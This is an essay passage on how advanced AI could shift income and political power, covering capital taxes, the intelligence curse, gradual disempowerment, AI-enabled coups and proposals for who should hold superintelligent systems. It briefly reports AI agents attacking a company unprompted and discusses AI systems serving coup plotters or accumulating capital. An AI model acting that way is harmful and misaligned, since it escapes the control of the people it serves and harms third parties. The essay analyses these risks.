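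Trammell bases his argument largely on analogies with past products, and he acknowledges that people might always prefer to watch human athletes and chess players. Even then, labour's share of income could stay high just because a few star performers earn so much, which would do little for anyone else.

### Who would bear a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality, and that it would have to be global because capital can move abroad. Albrecht argues that such a tax could hurt the workers it was meant to help, even if every country adopted it.

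Suppose savers will pay for a new oven only if it earns them 5% a year after tax, and the government starts taking half of all income from capital. An oven must now earn 10% before tax. Owners stop replacing old ovens until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Savers end up with the same 5%, but the bakers have fewer ovens, so their wages fall.

Giving the revenue to the bakers would not fully compensate them in the long run, because ovens that would have earned between 5% and 10% never get built. The bakers lose what those ovens would have produced beyond the return savers needed. Albrecht points out that Trammell and Patel's own assumptions make this loss worse. If machines can easily replace workers, and savers readily change how many machines they build, a tax will greatly reduce the number of machines.

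Heavy taxes on capital can discourage investment. This is a serious objection while workers still depend on capital, but a much weaker one under full automation. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, workers earn 100 dollars in total however much compute there is. Suppose a tax discouraged so much investment that compute fell from 9,900 units to 5,000. Workers would still earn 100 dollars, and a 2% tax on the owners' remaining income of 5,000 dollars would pay them another 100, doubling their income even though the economy was smaller.

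The right tax may therefore change as automation advances, and a government that acted too early could reduce wages that people still needed. Albrecht also notes that governments could still tax consumption or land even if wages fell to almost nothing.

### Whether inequality would matter amid plenty

In the example of the two families, the poorer one still has 29 million dollars. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi says he would be happy to live in such a world. If he and the people he loved had a thousand times as much as now and did not age, he would not mind others owning galaxies. He also cites a large review of studies that concluded that economic inequality does not in itself imply worse well-being or mental health. Tom Holden, another critic thezvi discusses, argues that inequality matters in what people consume but not in what they own.

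Abundance would not reach everyone automatically. Someone with no capital and no wage cannot buy food even if it costs one cent, so thezvi thinks people would need some redistribution to survive. He expects a very small tax would be enough because the economy would be so rich. Land would also stay scarce, so however rich ordinary people become, someone with a thousand times more money could still outbid them for a house or a view.

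A stronger reason to care about unequal wealth, which thezvi accepts, is that rich people can turn it into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says that people who dislike inequality reasonably fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. Holden's distinction does not remove this danger, because a billionaire who lives in a small flat but owns every newspaper consumes little and still has great influence.

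Ownership may also be less secure than Trammell and Patel assume. thezvi points out that their argument holds only if people keep their property and courts enforce their claims in a world where AI systems are more capable than any owner or judge. A person's shares have value only as long as whoever controls the courts, the police and the machines chooses to respect that person's ownership. If the law let AI systems own capital, the most capable investors among them might end up with most of it.

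Piketty sees property as the result of political choices. In his view, societies with similar technology have always been able to divide wealth in very different ways. He attributes the movement towards equality since the late 18th century to revolts, trade unions, the vote and taxes, including top income tax rates of 80% to 90% in the 20th century. This is compatible with Trammell and Patel's forecast, which describes what would happen without strong redistribution. But many of these victories depended on political leverage, which full automation could weaken along with wages.

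## The view that people who are not needed lose political power

Powerful people have often shared income and power with others because they needed their help. Factory owners needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and armies needed soldiers. Automation could end that need and remove one of the main reasons to share. Trammell and Patel warn that inequality will become extreme unless governments redistribute wealth. People who hold the view in this section doubt that a government would do so once it could manage without most of its citizens.

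### A bargain before and after automation

Suppose a man owns a business that brings him 100 units of income a year and needs its workers. A strike would cost him 60, so he will concede up to 60 to avoid it. If a superintelligent system then takes over nearly all the work, a strike would cost him only 2, and he will concede no more than that.

These numbers are the most the workers could get. The actual amount also depends on how long they can go without pay and how well they stick together. Suppose they settle for 30 a year, and the owner promises to pay it forever. Before automation, breaking the promise would save him 30 and cost him 60. After automation, it would still save him 30 but cost him only 2, so he would no longer have a selfish reason to keep paying, even though he could afford it as easily as before.

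Growth could soften this result. If automation raised the owner's income to 10,000 and a strike still cost him 2% of it, he would concede up to 200 to avoid one, more than his entire previous income. But the cost of a strike may not grow with the economy. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, workers earn exactly what they add to output, so the owners of compute would lose nothing if everyone stopped working.

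### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) compare advanced AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can help decide who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies have done their employees' laundry because a skilled programmer could easily leave for a competitor.

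A government funded by oil has less reason to spend money on its people. It needs roads to the port and enough workers to pump the oil, but better schools would not increase its oil revenue. Economists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth and more poverty the *resource curse*. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts a worse outcome for countries funded by AI. An oil state still needs some workers, soldiers and officials, all of whom AI could replace. It also has to prepare for the day the oil runs out, while AI would not run out.

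Oil has not ruined every country that has it. Norway is rich and democratic, and Oman's ruler greatly expanded public services while Equatorial Guinea's did not. Drago and Laine think Norway succeeded because it had built a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. The comparison supports their claim about incentives, but it suggests that good institutions built before the money arrives can outweigh those incentives.

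Imas expects people to keep paying for human teachers and carers. Drago and Laine reply that someone must have the money to pay them. Parents may strongly prefer a human teacher, but if they have no wages and the government gains nothing from funding schools, the teacher will not have a job.

Companies also need customers, which might give them a reason to make sure ordinary people have money to spend. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines how automation could cause a wider economic decline that hurts owners of capital as well as workers. Owners as a group might then benefit from supporting consumers, but a single company would not. If it gave people 100 dollars and received 1% of what they spent, it would get 1 dollar back. Drago and Laine add that owners could trade land, energy and robots with one another, so much of the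 economy might eventually run without ordinary customers.

They also argue from older history that technology can change whom rulers need. Bronze weapons were effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry replaced the elite, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

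### Carvalho's worst case

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme future. He gives a verbal account rather than a mathematical model, and deliberately explores a "tail risk", an outcome that may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. Three processes drive this outcome: economic power becomes concentrated, social classes stop depending on each other, and people lose their skills.

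Concentration begins when governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data because they want growth and fear falling behind rivals. The companies use their advantages to buy other businesses. They also gain power over their customers, because a firm that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around an AI system cannot easily go back. The AI company can then raise its price until it takes most of the firm's profit.

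In this scenario, automation would give AI companies the kind of leverage that workers used to have, because the companies could withhold their system as workers withhold their labour in a strike. If a country's businesses would lose 60 of their 100 units of income without the system, the country would concede up to 60 to keep it. Governments would be in a weak position to resist, because they would lose income tax just as more people needed welfare. Carvalho expects governments to negotiate with the AI companies over new taxes, which would give the companies influence over public spending.

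Carvalho compares the future with feudalism to explain how classes could stop depending on each other. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he relied on them for food and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. A rich family with advanced robots might not need anyone else. Carvalho imagines one that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars, pays wages or buys groceries, so the government has no transactions to tax. Drago and Laine expect governments to live increasingly on taxes from companies, but in Carvalho's example even that revenue could shrink.

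The loss of skills could weaken people's position even if AI stopped improving. Suppose a system beats 85% of programmers. If many students therefore decide not to learn programming, the next generation will be worse at it, and the same system might beat 95% of them. Employers would then have more reason to use the system, and young people would have fewer skilled colleagues to learn from.

Carvalho acknowledges that if AI became cheap enough for small organisations to run a comparable system on their own computers, no company could threaten to cut them off. But cheap machines would still replace workers, so social classes could stop depending on each other. His main remedy, a competition policy that limits economic control as well as high prices, would therefore deal with only part of the danger. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot and wants democracies other than the United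 States to develop their own AI systems.

The self-sufficient family is the least convincing part of the scenario. A family that made everything itself, including its computer chips, would give up the benefits of specialisation and trade, even if robots did the work. Carvalho also suggests that rich families might trade only with each other. This is more plausible, but a determined government could tax those trades.

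### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so make decisions faster. A ministry might use AI to assess applications that other AI systems wrote. People might get their news, entertainment and companionship from AI. Each change could be sensible on its own, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, government or culture.

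Kulveit and his co-authors think these institutions have served people partly because they needed people to function. Losses of influence can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that need few people can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made media can change what voters ask for.

Under gradual disempowerment, even the rich could lose control. Carvalho's car-factory family still gives the orders, but here a chief executive may own a company without being able to control it. If she overrules her AI system and her rivals do not overrule theirs, her company falls behind. Banerjee, Blin and colleagues (2026) similarly treat failures of social and political institutions as a separate risk from faults in AI models. A developer could confirm through testing that each model reliably follows instructions and still miss this risk.

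The number of holders of superintelligent systems affects how serious the danger is. A holder far ahead of everyone else could slow down without losing to a rival, so competition would not force it to hand over decisions. But the public would then have to bargain with a single holder who did not need them. A world with many holders might avoid that problem but still lead to gradual disempowerment.

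### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power deliberately and illegally. Coups have always required many people to cooperate, and they can fail when soldiers or officials refuse. If AI systems did those people's work and obeyed a small group, the group would need far fewer supporters. Its members might be political leaders, military officers or executives of an AI company.

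A coup of this kind could happen before full automation, while most people still had jobs and savings, if the state relied heavily on AI. Workers might still be able to resist, as German workers did in 1920, when a general strike helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, an attempt to overthrow the elected government. Strikes would become a weaker defence as automation advanced.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend making AI systems follow the law rather than the wishes of one leader, checking them for hidden loyalties, and preventing any small group from having sole access to the most capable systems. These measures would do little about the slower loss of leverage that Drago and Laine describe, which could happen without anyone breaking the law.

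### Leverage from disruption

Trammell and Patel point out that people can have leverage because they can disrupt production, as well as because they contribute to it. Unemployed people cannot strike, but they can block roads, occupy buildings or riot. If protesters could cost the owner in the earlier bargain 40 units by blocking access to his data centres, he would concede up to 40, even though he did not need their work.

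But he could also pay for protection. If guards and surveillance cost 5 units and reduced the possible damage to 5, he would afterwards concede no more than 5. Protecting the data centres and making that concession would cost him at most 10, so he would choose this over meeting a demand for more than 10, and the protesters would get less than they asked for. How much people can gain by threatening disruption depends on how cheaply AI can prevent it.

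Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt have led some oil-rich monarchies to build welfare states. They doubt that such pressure would work as well against a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect most threats early and use autonomous drones to defeat an uprising. Rulers could also withdraw concessions once the danger had passed.

Some evidence already supports this worry. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped reduce the unrest. Boix concludes in *AI and Democracy* that AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people. But China is an authoritarian state, and a democracy with strong courts might restrict such surveillance.

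AI could help protesters and rebels too, especially if many people could use it. But the same capabilities could help terrorists, and Drago and Laine expect a major attack to increase support for central control over AI. They want better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks so that governments have less reason to restrict who can use AI.

### Votes, courts and cheap redistribution

Employers don't need retired people, yet rich democracies pay them pensions. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and research that Carvalho cites attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. Carvalho thinks the United States cannot afford its welfare state in its present form, but that governments cannot dismantle it because the political consequences would be too severe.

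This is good evidence that voters can secure an income without offering their labour in return, but weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. Today's pensioners worked for decades. Today's workers provide much of the money for pensions, which they support partly because they expect to retire.

Constitutions and courts can protect people too, whether or not the economy needs them. A judge deciding whether the police may search a citizen's house does not consider how productive the citizen is. Drago and Laine agree that institutions are important, and think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. But they worry about how long institutions would last if the people who controlled most of the wealth and force had little reason to support them.

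Rich people might also accept redistribution without much of a fight if a very small tax were enough to support everyone, as thezvi expects. The bargain in which the owner concedes only 2 leaves out this possibility because it assumes that he never gives away more than he has to.

Carvalho replies that people who expect a universal basic income assume democracy will survive the concentration of wealth. Brookings' *AI's Economic Peril to Democracy* describes how democracy might fail. High inequality gives elites more influence and encourages corruption, populism and public discontent. These weaken democracy, which makes it harder to pass policies that reduce inequality, so inequality rises further. A shock such as the sudden loss of many jobs could speed up this cycle.

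If this is right, redistributing early would raise people's incomes and help to preserve the democracy they would need to defend those incomes later. A country that waited until most people had lost their jobs might be able to afford the necessary law but no longer have enough political support to pass it.

Acting early is difficult when people do not know who will lose. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, finds that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable to AI differ widely. This may help explain why public opinion is unsettled. Many people fear for their jobs, but a majority seem optimistic about AI's overall effect. Carvalho sees this uncertainty as an opportunity, because people who do not know whether they will win or lose have a reason to support protections for the losers. That reason may disappear once they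 find out.

### Keeping people needed

Governments and companies could try to develop AI that makes human work more valuable, instead of relying on redistribution. For example, an AI system might help nurses diagnose patients instead of replacing them. Nurses would then earn more and keep their ability to strike.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued for this approach in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He warned that workers lose economic and political bargaining power when AI imitates them, but said they can insist on a share of the gains when it helps them do new things. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made a similar case for "machine usefulness", arguing from the history of technology that progress spreads prosperity only when workers have enough power and machines raise the value of their work. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Inequality, and Democratic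 Backsliding* gives the example of the decades after the Second World War, when automation also created new tasks for workers and unions helped to spread the gains.

Acemoglu, Johnson and the economist David Autor have proposed steering technology by taxing labour and equipment more equally. Suppose a worker earns 20 dollars an hour and payroll taxes add another 5, while an untaxed machine could do the same work for 22. The employer buys the machine, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. Taxing the two equally would save the job and avoid spending 22 dollars on work that could be done for 20.

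If a machine could do a $20-an-hour worker's job for 50 cents an hour, the government could preserve the job by paying her employer a subsidy of $19.50 for each hour she worked, but she would still have no leverage. If she went on strike, her employer could use the machine at no extra cost. Her income would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying the subsidy, as it would with a basic income.

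A law could give people leverage by requiring human approval for important decisions, such as arrests. Officials could then stop an order by refusing to approve it, even if a machine could do the rest of their work. This protection would last only as long as someone enforced the law, and rival companies or countries without such a rule might act faster.

Acemoglu and Johnson did not expect AI to advance enough to cause mass joblessness, and thought it was more likely to lower many people's wages. Steering makes more sense in that future than under full automation, because people and machines would still work better together on many tasks.

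Drago and Laine recommend it for a different reason. They expect that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all human work, and admit that tools for workers are not a lasting solution. But they want to delay full automation so that societies have more time to strengthen their institutions and more people can acquire AI skills, data and businesses of their own. They also want AI to be cheap. A system that cost 20,000 dollars a year might be a bargain for a company replacing an employee, but too expensive for that employee to use to start a competing business.

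There may be less time than Drago and Laine hoped. In April 2025, they cited a trend in which the length of the software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. It suggested that AI was almost seven years from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, which would shorten the seven years to about four. Drago and Laine expected vaguer work that relies on local knowledge to take longer to automate. But they also forecast that AI will replace junior staff first and, at some firms, eventually the chief executive.

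For the period after that, they propose giving everyone an AI agent that knows its user's judgement and tastes and earns money for the user. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. A person could then have an income without working much, but whoever controlled the compute could still switch the agent off.

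## Views on who should hold the system

If a holder switched off people's AI agents, those people could turn to a rival, as long as one had a comparable system. Who holds the system therefore matters most if the first holder gets far ahead and stays there.

Bostrom calls the most extreme lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. A country, company or group has one if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination", whether or not it chose to. Military superiority is the obvious source, but economic growth might be another.

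### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country's economy could grow much larger than all the others combined, so that it could dominate them without attacking anyone. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the piece.

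Today, a larger economy does not pull away just because it is larger. If one country produces eight times as much as another and both grow at the same steady rate, it will still produce eight times as much in a century. Full automation could change this, because a country could use its output to build more machine workers, whose output would pay for still more. Davidson illustrates the result with a formula:

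Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a positive constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country that produces twice as much grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, the rest of the world together produces 40, and k is 0.001. The leader at first grows by 6% a year and the rest by 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
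|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can only describe growth until growth reaches some limit. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. He thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

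The leader in this example starts with more than half of the world's output, whereas the United States has about a quarter. If all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would behave like a single economy three times the size of the American one and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would take the American share to about 70%. This makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

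A country that stopped trading to protect its lead would produce less at first, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. Davidson considers a case in which ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover the loss in less than two years.

Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries could copy the leading country's technology. Countries that are behind can adopt inventions without having to make them, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the 20th century. Selling a superintelligent system's advice might also spread its inventions. For example, a German factory could buy advice from an American company's system and use it to build better robots in Germany. The American government could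 ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know them. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else if others did not attack it or cut off its trade.

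Scarce resources could also make a lead temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop and others could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader might prevent this by being the first to claim resources in space, which far exceed those on Earth, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the planet. But he leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

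His argument deliberately leaves out war. This is a large omission, because a country that expects a rival to outgrow it has a reason to attack while it still can.

The task would be harder for a single company. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of robots and factories, in a world with about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, though he later came to think faster growth was more plausible. The government would also have strong security reasons to step in.

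### A coalition of democracies

If anyone gets far ahead in AI, Amodei wants it to be a group of democracies. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente" that would secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' access to them and gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

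One argument for this proposal is that the likely alternative is a system held by an autocracy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and pointed to its autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. Voters and courts can at least remove or restrain a democratic government. The coalition also looks feasible, since its likely members already produce most of the world's economic output and control much of the chip supply chain.

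But a lead large enough to protect democracies would let them dominate everyone else. A country that had given up its own AI programme in return for a share would have little recourse if the coalition stopped paying. Members could not be sure they could trust each other either. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom unite and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared belief in democracy might hold a coalition together, but a member's government could stop being democratic.

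Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that better AI models would bring domination, because factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

### Rivals that deter each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals would use sabotage to stop any state that tried to gain sole control. Rivals could begin with spying and covert damage to the software that trains the AI, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

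Deterrence of this kind does not require rivals to trust one another or sign a treaty. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm from being dominated and 10 from sabotaging its rival, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of otherwise being dominated is above 10%.

Deterrence could go wrong with these same numbers. The rival might attack a leader that is building only an ordinary commercial system, because the leader can't convince it that the danger is below 10%. If the leader protected its data centres so well that attacking them meant a loss of 60 for the rival, it could continue until the rival thought the danger was 60%. Nobody knows at what point an AI project would make its owner unbeatable, whereas a nuclear launch is a clear event. If a country could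 gain a decisive advantage just by growing, its rivals would have to decide whether growth alone justified an attack.

Even if deterrence worked, it would do nothing to share income within each country. Countries too weak to threaten anyone's data centres would have no say.

### One project run by many states

A joint international project would replace the race to build AGI with a single developer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

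The proposal draws on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a global network of communications satellites from 1964. The United States began with a majority of the votes and later gave it up. This precedent is encouraging because it suggests that a leading country will sometimes join a shared project and accept less control over time. Giving up control of a superintelligent system would be much riskier, though, because unlike a satellite network, it could replace a country's workers and soldiers.

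Members' protection would depend on the voting rules. If the leading country held 52 of 100 votes and a simple majority were enough, the others could never stop it. If important decisions needed 67 votes, it would need support from members with at least 15. But the rules would protect members only while the project obeyed them. Most of the compute would probably be in a few countries, and a host government could send soldiers to take it. Because the project would be a monopoly, whoever seized it would have no rival developers.

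### Shares for investors everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and commit not to seize the companies, which would also need stronger corporate governance.

Bostrom describes open global investment as "basically the status quo", or rather something that today's arrangements partly resemble, so states would not have to design a new institution for it. He does not claim great confidence in the model. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, he considers it robust because it relies on property rights, which people have tested in practice far more than any new scheme. It could also ease rivalry, because a government that owned 5% of a foreign AI company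 would lose money by sabotaging its data centres.

Most people have little or nothing to invest, so they would gain little from dividends. If a country had 2% of the world's people but its citizens could afford only 0.1% of the shares, they would receive 0.1% of the dividends. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government, which could tax their dividends heavily or seize the company. If the system gave that government a decisive strategic advantage, other countries could do little about it.

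### Models that anyone can run

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough compute can run it. If the system in the heart-drug example were open-weight, a region that its developer had cut off could use a copy to design the drug. The developer could withhold later versions, but it could not take back copies that others already had.

That is also the main danger, because nobody could withdraw a copy from a terrorist either. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term. He worried that publishing source code and research could make the race closer as advanced AI arrived, so that a developer who paused for safety would lose. He was more positive about openness regarding safety methods and developers' goals.

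Publishing a model does not share the compute needed to run it. Someone with one computer and a company with a million could both use the same system, but the company could do a million times as much paid work with it. Open release would therefore prevent a monopoly on the model, but most of the income could still go to the owners of data centres.

### Nobody builds it yet

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it.

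A ban would avoid a choice that people might not be able to undo. Under each of the other proposals, someone could gain a decisive advantage before anyone knew whether the protections worked. Waiting would give societies time to test those protections, and workers would keep their leverage while people bargained over the rules. But people would wait longer for cures, and they would still have to decide who should hold the system once the ban ended.

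It would also have to hold in every country able to build the system. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests only where other countries could detect them, and allowed underground tests. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

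The same article describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two countries. In one outcome, both countries would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not. In another, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. According to the article, the second problem is solved in the model if the country behind takes the danger of a catastrophe more seriously, but not if its chips are cut off.

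### The six positions side by side

| Position | Who decides | Who earns | Who can be excluded | If the holder changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments, especially the strongest | Members and countries that accept their offer | Adversaries and countries that refuse | Countries that gave up their own AI have little recourse |
| Mutual deterrence | Each state that has a system | Whoever each state allows | Countries too weak to threaten sabotage | Rivals may attack its data centres |
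| Joint project | Member states, by vote | Members, as the treaty provides | Non-members | Members can outvote one another, but a host could seize the project |
| Open global investment | Company boards, shareholders and the host government | Shareholders | People with nothing to invest | Shareholders can sue, but the host government can change the law |
| Open release | Anyone with enough compute | Mainly owners of compute | People without compute | Existing copies keep working |
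| No one yet | Governments that enforce the ban | No one | Everyone, for as long as the ban lasts | A state that breaks the ban may gain a head start |

Some of these proposals could be combined. Rivals might use the threat of sabotage to enforce a ban, or a joint project might sell shares to the public. But a joint project could not keep a monopoly if the system were openly released, because anyone could then run it without the project's permission.

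### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

American policy is closest to the competitive half of Amodei's entente. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its agreements about super intelligence also cover existing systems.

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He thought a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and proposed three steps:

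- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

According to The New Indian Express, the last step of Amodei's plan has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China, so he is asking China to cooperate with countries that are trying to stay ahead of it.

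Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry should not regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

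In late September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These commitments could make the systems safer, but they do not limit how far ahead a company may get or require it to share what it earns.

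The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*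 (2026).

Later in November, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

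Most countries have no part in these negotiations. Kumari warns that if the United States and China remain dominant, their decisions could determine how the rest of the world governs AI.

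## Whether AI is replacing labour so far

Employment at a large sample of American firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from the company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper finds no sign of widespread job losses from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that also found no clear link between AI and overall employment.

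Total employment is a poor guide to whether AI complements or replaces labour, because workers whom AI replaces may find other jobs. Data on the workers and tasks that AI affects most are more informative.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

An occupation's *exposure* is an estimate of how many of its tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time. Exposure is high for software developers and low for construction labourers. High exposure does not mean that AI will replace the worker, since a tool that saves time can also make a worker more valuable.

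Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

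Since 2022, firms have hired fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI, but they have mostly not dismissed those they already employed. Young workers in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them.

AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on whether people ask it to do tasks or to help with them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations using data from Anthropic that separate these two kinds of request to its model Claude. Where the share of requests to do a task was one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out figures are) higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Where the share of requests for help was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers in their forties grew by about 2 points more.

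AI could therefore replace beginners while complementing experienced workers in the same office. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is worse at judgement that comes from practice than at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later decline reversed that boom. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the boom could explain 13 of those points, but not the other 17.

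Education could explain part of the rest. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated decline since November 2022 from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills. But if graduates are struggling because AI can do what universities teach, the smaller figure leaves out part of that effect.

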